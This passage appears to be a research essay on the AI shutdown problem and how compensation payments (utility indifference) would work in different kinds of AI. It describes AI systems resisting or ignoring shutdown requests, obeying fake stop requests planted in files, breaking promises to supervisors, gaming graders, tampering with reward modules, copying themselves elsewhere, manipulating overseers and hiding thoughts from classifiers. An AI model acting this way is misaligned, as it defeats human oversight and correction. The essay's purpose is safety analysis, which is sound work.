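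| Plan | Payment set in advance, given no press | Payment set in advance, button held up | Payment set at the press | Whole plan evaluated with button held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arm presses on tails | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arm presses on heads | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

John Wentworth's forum post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* evaluates whole plans in this way and needs no compensation. The AI contains two planners. One maximizes normal utility as if the button will stay unpressed, and the other maximizes shutdown utility as if someone will press it. Both must agree on each action, or the AI falls back on a default. Neither planner can gain by influencing the button, because each treats the button's position as set by something outside the world.

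The first planner therefore acts on the false belief that nothing could ever press the button. As acknowledged in the discussion under the post, the design probably also inherits the usual failures of causal decision theory. These arise when someone has predicted the agent's choice, for example by simulating the agent, so that the choice and the prediction are correlated although neither causes the other. The suggested remedy is to imagine the button held up in every simulation too.

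Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two other counterfactual methods, both of which rely on "unriggable" events, whose probability the agent can't change. Their robot at the concert venue handed out too many wristbands because it would later earn a reward for serving anyone who wore one. In the first method, the reward for serving depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of checking everybody's ID. That depends on whether the guest is old enough, which the robot can't change. The default policy can score badly, as this one does, because the robot never has to follow it.

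Under this method, an AI with a shutdown button would respond to whether people would have pressed the button if the AI had behaved in the default way, and might ignore the press they actually made. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is no use to people who want real control over the agent.

In their second method, a human rechecks one guest in a hundred and corrects any wrong wristband, and only those guests count toward the reward for serving drinks. The robot can't make a guest older or influence who gets rechecked, so extra wristbands don't increase its reward. When it serves drinks, it still goes by the actual wristband, because a rechecked guest's wristband is always right. It behaves as if the human checked every guest, even though it knows that the human skips 99 in a hundred.

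In general, designers who want behavior to depend on an event X, such as a press, need two unriggable stand-ins, one for X and one for its absence. The stand-in for X can never be more likely than X would be if the agent did its best to prevent X, and the stand-in for X's absence can never be more likely than that absence would be if the agent did its best to cause X. Each must be statistically independent of the reward attached to it, and at least one must always remain possible. Once X is certain, the stand-in for its absence has probability zero, so the agent pursues only the reward attached to X. Armstrong's quantum measurement is a similar device.

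Believing that no press will come can make an agent reckless. Suppose someone offers it a bet that wins 1 if there is no press and loses 100 if there is, and the two are equally likely. The bet loses 49.5 on average. But if the baseline is what the agent would have had without the press, the compensation refunds the 100 and adds the 1 the agent would have won. The agent accepts the bet because it comes out 1 ahead either way.

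If designers calculated the baseline with the bet already lost, the agent would refuse the bet. But an agent that would lose 100 because of a press for any other reason would then want to prevent the press. To keep the agent indifferent, designers have to calculate the baseline using the press as evidence of earlier events, such as the coin landing tails, while leaving out the press's own effects. An agent compensated this way will accept bad bets against its own shutdown, a fault that Soares and colleagues also found in Armstrong's version.

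## Writing the compensation into a reward module

Whichever baseline designers choose, the compensation needs four things from the machine it goes into:

- a place to write the extra term;
- a reliable signal that someone has pressed the button;
- an estimate of what continuing would have been worth, because this is the amount the term pays;
- a test of proper shutdown, because otherwise an agent could collect the payment and carry on working.

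Armstrong devised the technique for agents that have all four more or less by definition. A language model lacks most of them once its training is over. A brain-like AI has three of the four, and its programmers can partly work around the missing one.

### An agent with a written utility function

In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the designers write the compensation f directly into U. The button press is one of the agent's observations, so U can depend on it. The agent already predicts normal utility for every action it considers, and f uses those predictions. The programmers supply the shutdown utility, U_S, which tests for proper shutdown.

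Soares and colleagues admit that this last step is unrealistic. U_S would have to give a low score to an agent that turns off its own computer but leaves a copy running elsewhere, and to one that stops halfway through landing an aircraft. But the only difficulty is finding the right definition of U_S. If someone found it, they could write it down and the agent would act on it.

In this design, the agent compares plans by their expected utility, so the compensation f affects its choices even if nobody has ever pressed the shutdown button.

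### A language model trained by reinforcement learning

Nobody can edit a language model's utility function, but developers write the reward functions used to train it. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A commenter on Byrnes's post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that the grader may be a language model that interprets a written specification of good conduct.

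Developers could add a compensation term to this reward, but it would operate only during training. When a user tells the finished model to stop, nothing calculates a reward, and the model's response depends on the dispositions it acquired in training. The finished model also usually lacks an estimate of the value of continuing. Some training algorithms use a critic to make this estimate, but developers don't normally ship the critic with the model. Other algorithms compare several attempts at the same task instead.

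A test of proper shutdown is easier to obtain, because a grader that can read a transcript can judge whether the agent stopped. The signal that the shutdown button was pressed is less secure, because it usually arrives as text mixed in with the rest of the model's input, and anyone who can insert text there can forge it.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured how models respond to such signals. They cut off 150 recordings of software work at ten points each, inserted a request to stop, and gave the model a way to check the request's signature. With seven models and six kinds of request, this made 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models carried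 on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and gave unfinished work as the reason. In a smaller run of the command-line tasks without the signature check, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23%. The researchers also hid fake requests in files that the models were reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones. The method tests only whether a model complies with a request, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that talked its operator out of ever making one would get a perfect score.

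### What the module can sense

The obvious place for the compensation in a brain-like AI is the reward module, which, unlike a language model's training reward, keeps running for as long as the AI keeps learning. The module is a tiny part of the program but has a large effect. Byrnes's example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* is AlphaZero, which learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If programmers swapped the signs, it would become very good at losing. The compensation might take only a few lines of code, but a mistake in them could have just as large an effect.

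The press signal is easy to provide. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an AI whose reward function reads a physical button on a wall, and programmers could connect a shutdown button in the same way. The module would register the press as a voltage on one input, regardless of how the learned part of the AI interpreted the scene. Forging the signal would require tampering with the hardware.

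Brains contain similar connections, such as the one behind the mouse's escape reflex. As *Two subsystems* explains, this reflex relies on the brainstem's own visual processing. Evolution could not have wired it to the visual cortex, because the cortical neurons that will come to represent an approaching bird are not fixed in advance.

A test of proper shutdown is much harder to write. The AI has to learn what "shut down safely" means, and the reward module has no access to learned concepts. The module can read a sensor on the power supply or on a motor, but no such sensor shows whether the AI has left a program running on a rented server. A reward intended for safe shutdown would therefore reward the AI for appearing to be off.

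Programmers could try to supply the missing concept, for example by labeling recordings of good and bad shutdowns, training an extra predictor on the labels, and feeding the predictor's output to the module. But the predictor would be another learned component, and it might misclassify situations unlike those in the recordings.

It may be better to give the AI less to do in its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues need U_S because their agent carries out the shutdown itself. The hand-written part of a brain-like AI can act without the learned part, as the brainstem does, which *Two subsystems* calls a good plan when an action has to work from birth or when a single mistake would be fatal. Programmers could write the shutdown as a reflex of this kind. When the signal arrived, the code would take control of the motors, put down whatever the robot was carrying and cut the power. The reflex would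 not need the AI's cooperation, so the module would not have to test for it. However, the reflex could not recall a sub-agent that the AI had set running the day before, so the requirement about sub-agents would remain unmet.

### Where the estimate comes from

The value of another week's work on a cure for cancer depends on how the experiments are going. Hand-written code can't work that value out, but the critic can, and it outputs the result as a single number. The reward module can give that amount as compensation without interpreting the concepts behind it. In Byrnes's design, the hand-written part already receives this number.

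The payment has to match the AI's own estimate. In an appendix, Armstrong and O'Rourke already use learned estimates this way, calculating corrections from the values that two standard learning algorithms store for each action. An error in the critic's estimate will cause an error in the payment.

| Need | Agent with a written utility function | Language model trained by reinforcement learning | Brain-like AI |
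|---|---|---|---|
| Place for the term | The utility function | The training reward, which plays no part in use | The reward module, which keeps running |
| Signal of the press | An observation that U can refer to | Usually text, which others can forge | A wire from the button |
| Estimate of continuing | Calculated from U_N | Usually none after training | The critic's current estimate |
| Test of proper shutdown | U_S, taken as given | A grader's reading of the transcript, during training | Only what sensors detect, unless a hand-written reflex does the work |

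### Deriving the payment

Let s be the AI's situation at the moment of the press, and V(s) the critic's estimate of all the reward still to come. Assume that no other reward arrives at that moment and that the off state is worth 0, as is conventional. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that an ending is usually treated as a state that leads only to itself and yields no further reward.

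Without any payment, the prediction error at the press is

0 + 0 − V(s) = −V(s).

If the critic expected 10 and shutdown gives 0, the error is −10, and the critic lowers its estimate for whatever the AI was perceiving and thinking just before. After a few presses, the critic will give low scores to thoughts that lead toward the button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also assigns shutdown a value of 0, and proves that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0.

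If the module pays V(s) at the press, the error becomes

V(s) + 0 − V(s) = 0.

The critic makes no adjustment, so it learns to treat the press as neither good nor bad. This conclusion comes from the learning rule rather than from an experiment, and nobody can test it on a brain-like AI until one exists.

The result is a special case of the extra reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke give an agent when it changes reward functions. After a shutdown the agent expects 0, so the penalty disappears and the bonus is V(s). This is an advantage because the penalty subtracts shutdown utility, and LessWrong's article on utility indifference treats any such term as suspect on the principle "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". If programmers later added a reward for shutting down well, they would have to bring the penalty back to keep the error at zero.

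The compensation can also be negative. If the AI's work is going badly and V(s) is −4, a press without compensation produces an error of +4, and the critic learns that being switched off is better than continuing. Compensation of −4 removes this error too.

Too large a shutdown reward would produce something like the AI in *Reward button alignment*. Byrnes compares the button in that post to an addictive drug, and expects that a few presses would be enough to make a brain-like AI plan skillfully to get more. Such an AI might eventually seize the button or manipulate people into pressing it. A shutdown reward of 15 when the critic expects 10 would produce an error of +5 and start the AI in that direction. A reward of V(s) would leave no positive error for the critic to learn from.

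The assumption that no other reward arrives matters because, when one does, the module has to count it first and then deliver the critic's latest estimate. In the earlier example, the critic predicted 10, received a reward of 4 and then predicted only 3 more. The resulting error of −3 gives accurate information about the AI's work. If someone presses the button at that moment, the module should deliver 3, which leaves the error at −3. If it delivered the old estimate of 10 on top of the 4, the error would be 4 + 10 − 10 = +4, and the critic would wrongly give the press credit.

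Byrnes suspects that in the brain, the hand-written part of the reward replaces the critic's estimate instead of adding to it, and that the critic then learns from the difference between the two. In a machine built this way, giving a reward of V(s) means leaving the critic's estimate in place, so programmers would only have to make sure that nothing overrides it when the button is pressed.

### A precedent in robot training

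Engineers already use a critic's estimate to replace the later rewards that a learning system misses when it is interrupted, though for another reason. Simulated robots usually train in short episodes, and the simulation resets when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues argue that training code should distinguish these resets from real endings, such as a fall. After a real ending, the critic should learn from the last reward alone. After a time limit, it should learn from the last reward plus its own estimate for the robot's final state, because the robot would have continued without the limit.

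They tested this in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and time ran out after three steps. A learner that treated the time limit as a real ending headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. A learner that could observe the time remaining stayed where it was if it had too few steps left to reach a goal. The learner that received the critic's estimate at the time limit headed for the more rewarding goal, as if time would never run out. A compensated agent should likewise choose as if nobody were going to press its shutdown button.

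The difference also appeared in a simulated hopping robot. When the learner could see the clock, the robot threw itself forward at the end of the episode to gain a little more distance. With the critic's estimate added, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) put the compensation directly into the reward in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once and reset each one after 20 seconds if it had not fallen. At each time-out, their code added the critic's prediction of all future reward to the reward. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the team then transferred the learned behavior to real machines.

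The compensation is therefore practical, and it keeps a learner from treating an interruption as a loss. But the robots in these experiments could not influence the clock, so the results don't show how a machine would behave if it could protect its button.

Rudin and colleagues apply the correction to time-outs because the robots cannot see the clock, so the critic cannot predict when a time-out will come. A brain-like AI, however, might see its programmer walking toward the button, and its critic would have a value estimate for that sight. The module gives a reward equal to the estimate, so the error is zero whether the estimate is still 10 or has already dropped to 2. The reward therefore confirms whatever the critic expected just before the press, including an expectation that the press will be bad.

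### The evidence from dopamine

The learning rule in the derivation has good support from neuroscience, because dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like the prediction error in the formula. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* summarizes the classic recordings by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which these neurons responded with a burst when an animal received an unexpected reward. If the animal had learned that a signal reliably predicted the reward, the neurons did not respond when the reward arrived. If the predicted reward failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate. The review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the size of the response varies with the gap between the reward and the expectation.

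Zero error also means no learning in these theories. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* notes that an animal learns to connect a signal with a reward only if the reward is unexpected, so presenting the two together is not enough. A compensation of V(s) relies on the same principle, because it is exactly as large as the critic expected and so causes no learning.

The match in real brains is imperfect. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* mentions an experiment in which 12% of the neurons still responded to fully predicted rewards, possibly because the complicated task left the monkeys less certain of what was coming. Some responses also persisted in rodents. Programmers could avoid this problem by making the error in their own code exactly zero. The recordings support the learning rule, but they do not test the compensation,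 because the animals were expecting one particular reward, whereas the module would replace all the reward the AI expected from then on with a single sum.

They do suggest that the module has to set the expected future reward to 0 in the same step in which it gives the compensation. When a reward comes late, the neurons' firing drops at the usual time and rises when the reward arrives, so the timing of a reward matters as well as its size. Suppose the module gives a reward of 10 but the AI stays on for another second, with the critic still expecting 10 more. The critic would then learn from a false error of 10 + 10 − 10 = +10, and from another of −10 if it learns once more as the AI goes off.

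### If the power goes first

None of this happens if the button cuts the power before the learning step runs. The module issues no compensation, the AI calculates no prediction error, and the critic stays as it was. Setting the compensation at 0, V(s) or 1,000 would make no difference to what the AI learned. Compensation is unnecessary for a sudden power cut, because the correct amount would also have left the critic unchanged.

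The compensation matters when the AI learns from a press and then runs again. Programmers might press the button many times during training, or restart the AI after a repair and let it learn from stored records of its last moments. Ordinary training code could then mistake the interruption for a real ending. Rudin and colleagues found that a widely used interface for training environments did not distinguish time-outs from real endings, and that popular software did not account for the difference. If a restarted AI used similar code, it would treat its last record as a real ending, calculate an error of −V(s), and learn to avoid the press, even though the sudden cut had originally kept it from learning anything.

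The programmers could instead have the button pause the AI before it cuts the power. Byrnes describes a similar sequence in *Reward button alignment*, where the AI sends an email, the programmers pause the AI while they decide on a score, and the reward arrives when they let it continue. At a shutdown, the hand-written code would freeze the AI's actions, read V(s), deliver the compensation, set the expected future to 0, run one learning step, save the critic and turn off the power. But the learning machinery would have to keep working for a moment after the press, which may not be acceptable in an emergency.

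An agent with a written utility function takes the compensation into account while planning. A brain-like AI can learn about the compensation only through prediction errors, and correct compensation produces none, so it is not obvious that the compensation would change what the AI wants.

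## Whether the payment changes what the agent wants

The AI that wants to cure cancer rejects the thought of letting its programmer reprogram it, even though nobody has ever done so. It would probably resist the first press of its shutdown button for the same reason. Months of reward for progress have taught the critic to give a low score to stalled work, which is part of the thought "she switches me off and the work stops." The reward module's code may already include compensation for shutdown, but the module hasn't delivered any yet, so the critic's estimate leaves it out.

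Programmers could tell the AI about the compensation, and the AI might believe them. But the AI wouldn't crave the compensation until it had received it a few times, just as a person who has only heard about cocaine doesn't crave it.

### What the first presses teach

Even after several presses, compensation that is correct when the button is pressed can still leave the AI with a reason to avoid the press. Suppose the critic's estimate is 10 while the AI works. When the programmer walks toward the button, the AI realizes that its work is about to stop, and the estimate drops to 2. No reward arrives at that moment, so the prediction error is 0 + 2 − 10 = −8. The critic lowers its estimate for whatever led up to that moment, such as leaving the laboratory door unlocked, and the AI learns to keep the door locked. When the programmer presses the button, the module gives a reward equal to the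 current estimate of 2, so the error is 0 and the AI learns nothing from the press itself.

The module could instead give a reward of 10, the estimate from before the programmer came into view. The error at the press is then 10 + 0 − 2 = +8, so the critic raises its estimate for seeing her approach. If it moves the estimate halfway to 10 each time, the estimate goes from 2 to 6 after one press, 8 after two and 9 after three. As the estimate nears 10, the AI gradually loses its reason to lock the door.

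This earlier baseline brings back an old problem, because the estimate might have dropped when an experiment failed, just before the programmer happened to walk in. Giving the AI 10 would then reward it for a press that followed bad news, which is how the agent with the mechanical arm gained from its coin. To avoid this, the module would need information about why the estimate dropped, but it receives only the estimate itself.

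### If the AI values its task

Suppose the programmers solve this problem and the critic learns that shutdown button presses bring reward. The thought of a press is then attractive because of the reward and unattractive because the work would be left unfinished. An AI that has come to value a cure for its own sake may still reject the thought, just as the novelist who refuses to die before finishing the book would not change their mind on hearing that death is pleasant.

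Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent of this kind in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. A person presses a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a can, and the AI comes to value putting trash away. When it later gets the chance to press the button itself, it declines because the extra reward would make it care less about putting trash away.

Turner argues that an AI won't necessarily end up wanting its reward button pressed. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* asked how this fits with Byrnes's view that an AI can become addicted to the button. Byrnes replied that both arguments are correct, because his own describes how programmers could produce that desire if they set out to. Byrnes also expects a capable brain-like AI to prefer keeping its current values, even if changing them would bring more reward.

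That preference makes the compensation harder to teach. If an AI foresees that a few highly rewarded button presses would make it care less about cancer, it has a reason to avoid them, as people avoid heroin. So programmers would have to press the button early, while the AI either can't avoid the presses or doesn't understand what they will do to it.

### If the AI values reward

*Reward button alignment* describes how to make a button press attractive to an AI. Once the AI has learned a good deal about the world, for example from YouTube, programmers connect a button to the reward function and let the AI watch them press it, perhaps on video. They must keep other rewards, such as one for satisfying curiosity, much smaller than the button's reward, or switch them off and reset the critic to zero. They also need a record of keeping their promises, so that the AI trusts them to press the button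 when they say they will.

Byrnes thinks a few presses would then be enough. He doesn't think all reinforcement learning needs millions of rewards, as AlphaZero did to become good at Go. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can book another table and work out which bus to take around the roadworks. The AI likewise already knows how to plan, so it needs reward only to learn what it wants. The connection between the press and the reward is also easy for the critic to learn, because the press is conspicuous and always comes just before the reward.

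A shutdown button is just as conspicuous, so a few overpayments could make an AI want to be shut down. But programmers can't turn off the other rewards, as the recipe requires, because those rewards make the AI do its task. The compensation therefore has to compete with them.

Byrnes calls reward button alignment "a terrible plan", though it could produce useful work for a while. He imagines giving an AI $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion, after a year of checking for lawbreaking. Manipulating him or stealing the button would also get the AI its reward, and he expects both to become easier than doing the work as the AI becomes more capable. The AI might drug people so that they want to press the button, build a robot to press it, or get rid of anyone who could interfere.

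He is unsure which of these it would choose, because the choice depends on how the critic scores unfamiliar situations. One commenter doubted that the AI would go on wanting the button at all, since addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes answered that addicts have other desires that compete with the drug, which is why his recipe removes the competing rewards first. An AI with a task would keep some competing desires, so the commenter's doubt applies more strongly to a shutdown button.

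Other safeguards can delay an AI from taking control of its rewards. Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI could receive secret numbers as reward tokens, which guards could destroy if it tried to seize them. The first token would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever get, and the second 99% of the remainder, so the AI would have little reason to risk the next token for the sake of later ones. Byrnes thinks such tokens are only slightly better than a button on a wall. Having one AI criticize another's plans might not help, because both would benefit from controlling the buttons.

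Wanting the button pressed is still different from wanting reward as such, just as wanting to eat is different from wanting the reward that eating brings. Byrnes thinks his AI would probably not want reward as such, but he can't rule it out. Compensation would be well suited to an AI that did, because it would accept reward in exchange for leaving its work unfinished.

Suppose the AI expects a reward of 10 from honest work and 1,000 from seizing the reward module. Once it has decided to seize the module, its critic's estimate is 1,000, so it would receive 1,000 if someone pressed the shutdown button. If it trusts the module to deliver that reward, it has no reason to resist a press even in the middle of the theft, which is a real advantage. But the compensation gives it no reason to call off the theft, and once it controls the module it can disconnect the button. The advantage also disappears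 if the code limits any single reward to 100, because the AI would then receive 900 less from a press than from completing the theft.

An AI that wants reward would also have a reason to inflate the critic's estimate. Usually the critic lowers an overly hopeful estimate when the reward fails to arrive. At a shutdown, the module gives the estimate as reward, and nothing comes afterwards to show that it was wrong. The AI could therefore gain by concentrating on an unrealistically promising plan just before someone presses the shutdown button.

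### Which kind of AI training produces

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help the user behave the same whenever the grader rewards helping the user.

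The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, such as memos, news articles and transcripts, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes in the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader. The documents have to include both preferences, because a model trained only on the grader's preference might infer that users want the same thing.

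Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to recognize this as a test. One model sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

The method worked fairly well on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly, possibly because the original model already did.

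Højmark and colleagues then tested four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 retrained versions of each stage and compared their code on 14 sets of tasks. The tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late stages, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three sources instead, the models' choices changed much less.

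They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report. The late version's rate before it read the documents was close to 87%, so most of the difference comes from the model behaving better when it thinks the grader rewards honesty.

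These models changed their behavior after reading about a reward they had not received. An AI like this might take compensation into account before anyone had pressed its shutdown button, much as an agent with a written utility function does. But the same AI would also have a reason to take control of the reward module.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

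*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

Højmark and colleagues' measurement can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader for another reason, such as avoiding modification. The difference matters at shutdown, because the second model would have no use for a reward that arrives just as it is switched off.

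Several theoretical studies examine why a trait such as reward-seeking would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, explains mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that have been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

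Training can also spread a trait that isn't itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no action displayed the trait, training could not change how common it was. By the same logic, reward can't strengthen an AI's willingness to be shut down if the AI never shows any.

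Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural goal for training to produce because it is simple and needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of several related goals. For instance, an AI might want to be the kind of AI that training preserves. Compensation would matter little to this AI if it took shutdown as a sign that training had selected against it.

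Byrnes warns against drawing conclusions about brain-like AI from language models. In *The technical alignment problem*, he attributes language models' abilities overwhelmingly to imitation of human text, and calls the two kinds of AI "profoundly different algorithm classes". Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model's behavior directly, whereas a brain-like AI chooses among plans with a critic that keeps learning. The o3 experiments show that rewarding results can produce an AI that cares about its grader, but not how likely this is in a brain-like AI. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to mostly want the things that come just before reward.

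### Rewards for outward behavior

Byrnes thinks most reward functions have a deeper fault, which is that they are behaviorist. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on the AI's outward actions or on the state of the world. Almost every reward in the research literature is behaviorist, including rewards for winning at chess or balancing a pole. A reward that also depends on what the AI is thinking is not behaviorist. Compensation is a mixed case, because an outside event triggers it but the amount comes from the critic.

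He believes that behaviorist rewards always lead to scheming in brain-like AI. Because such a reward can respond only to what it detects, the AI learns to value seeming to finish its task and to dislike getting caught misbehaving. It may then send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power, which could help it with almost anything it wants. This argument doesn't require the AI to want reward or tamper with the module.

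An AI trained to shut down on these terms might promptly switch itself off in front of its programmers after leaving a copy running elsewhere. Exact compensation removes one motive for this, because the AI no longer loses reward when the shutdown button is pressed. Motives from the rest of the reward function remain, such as the desire to see the work completed.

Hiding the reward button might change what the AI wants. In Byrnes's email example, the programmers score the AI's work during a pause, and the AI never sees a button. Byrnes compares the result to the satisfaction of eating when hungry. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* suggested that an AI trained this way would come to value good work for its own sake and would protect that value even after discovering the button. But the commenter also pointed out that students punished for cheating may conclude that cheating is wrong,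 or may just wait until the teacher leaves the room. Byrnes agreed that an AI that genuinely wanted to do its task would be much better, but he thinks it is harder to produce than the commenter supposed.

Another commenter thought that reward-seeking could be useful for a time. An AI that cares only about reward in its current short task has less reason to scheme for the distant future, and may be easier to manage than one with long-term goals. The compensation for shutting it down would also be small, because the AI would lose only the reward from the rest of that task.

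Byrnes's argument shows that the rewards an AI receives can fit a sneaky critic as well as an honest one. This supports the claim that such rewards can lead to scheming, but doesn't show that they always do. Still, anyone relying on a shutdown button needs a reason to expect the honest critic, and rewarding outward behavior doesn't provide one.

### Remedies for reward tampering

Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna set out the main formal remedies for reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function itself, or it can corrupt the function's input, for example by covering a camera with a picture of a clean room.

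One way to remove an agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function is to make it judge every possible future with its current function. Suppose the agent could rewrite the function to give 1,000 for doing nothing. Its current function gives no reward for doing nothing, so the plan scores badly and the agent has no reason to carry it out.

This can make the agent harder to correct. If it takes into account that its later self will follow whatever function is in place then, it has a reason to protect the present function from everyone, including its programmers. Everitt and his co-authors therefore describe a second version, which plans as if the present function will always guide its actions. Such an agent has no reason to change or protect the function. It treats reprogramming much as a utility-indifferent agent treats its button, and it has a similar weakness, because it doesn't prepare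 for the change.

One suggested solution to the second kind of tampering is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what its sensors show. An agent that covers its own camera still believes the room is dirty, so it gains no reward by covering it.

Both remedies assume more than a brain-like AI provides. The first needs a reward function that can score imagined futures, but the reward module reads sensors, which can't detect future events. The second needs designers who can find the relevant beliefs inside the agent and write a reward function in terms of them, but the module has no direct access to learned concepts.

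The critic provides part of the first remedy without being designed to. It uses its current values to score a plan to seize the module, so an AI that has learned to care about cancer may find the plan unappealing, however much reward it would bring. But this protection lasts only until the AI tampers once, perhaps by accident. The critic then learns from the resulting reward and scores the next plan to tamper much higher.

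### A module that reads the plan

Programmers could also try to correct a plan's score while the AI is still considering the plan. The correction would then take effect before the first press, and it wouldn't depend on the AI caring about reward. Byrnes now regards rewards that depend on the AI's thoughts as the only hope for brain-like AI, although he expects many such designs to fail. In *The technical alignment problem*, he suggests that a system for interpreting the planner's thoughts could feed directly into the reward. He believes the brain already has something similar, in the form of learned predictors that send its hand-written part signals about what a thought is likely to lead to.

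In the cancer example, continuing to work scored 0.6, letting the programmer intervene scored 0.2, and tricking her scored 0.5. If a classifier recognizes that letting her intervene involves a shutdown, and the module raises that plan's score by 0.4, the plan scores 0.6, the same as working undisturbed. Tricking her still scores 0.5, so the AI lets her intervene.

The classifier has to recognize shutdown inside a plan, which is harder than recognizing it in a video. Programmers can label the moments when the AI watches someone switch off a machine or when they press the AI's own shutdown button, but they can't easily label its thoughts about a future shutdown. The classifier would therefore learn mainly from what the AI perceives and then have to work on what it imagines.

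Some evidence suggests that such a classifier is possible. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of being graded, although it never mentioned this. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior. These results show that software can detect some of a language model's unspoken thoughts, but not how many it misses.

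The correction could fail if the classifier misses even part of a thought. If the module scales the correction by the classifier's confidence, a confidence of 60% raises the score of accepting shutdown only to 0.44, and the AI goes back to tricking its programmer. Accepting shutdown scores at least as high as the trick only if the classifier's confidence is 75% or more. If the AI becomes so persuasive that the trick scores 0.59, the required confidence rises to 97.5%.

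False alarms cause a different problem. The AI might consider switching off a hospital's computers to free up electricity for its research. If the classifier mistakes this for a plan to shut down the AI, the module makes a harmful plan look better.

The correction also has to change as the critic learns. The critic learns from the corrected score, so its own estimate for accepting shutdown gradually rises from 0.2 toward 0.6. If the module keeps adding 0.4, the total reaches 1.0, and the AI starts to prefer being shut down to working. The module could avoid this by replacing the score with 0.6 instead of adding to it. But then every plan that includes a shutdown scores the same, whether the AI first puts down a beaker of acid or drops it. Worse, the AI could make a bad plan look good by adding a shutdown to the end of it.

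Armstrong's formula for the detonator suggests a better rule. The module would subtract the critic's average score for plans with a shutdown and add its average score for plans without one. The correction would shrink to zero as the two averages converged, and safer shutdowns would still score higher than careless ones. To estimate the averages, the module needs a fair sample of both kinds of plan, but the planner doesn't produce one because it drops thoughts that score badly and develops those that score well.

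This selection can also work against the classifier. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Exact indifference reduces the danger, because an AI that hid its acceptance of shutdown from the classifier would only lose the correction. The danger returns if programmers also use the classifier to penalize plans to resist shutdown. A plan to delay the programmer "for her own safety" might then escape the penalty.

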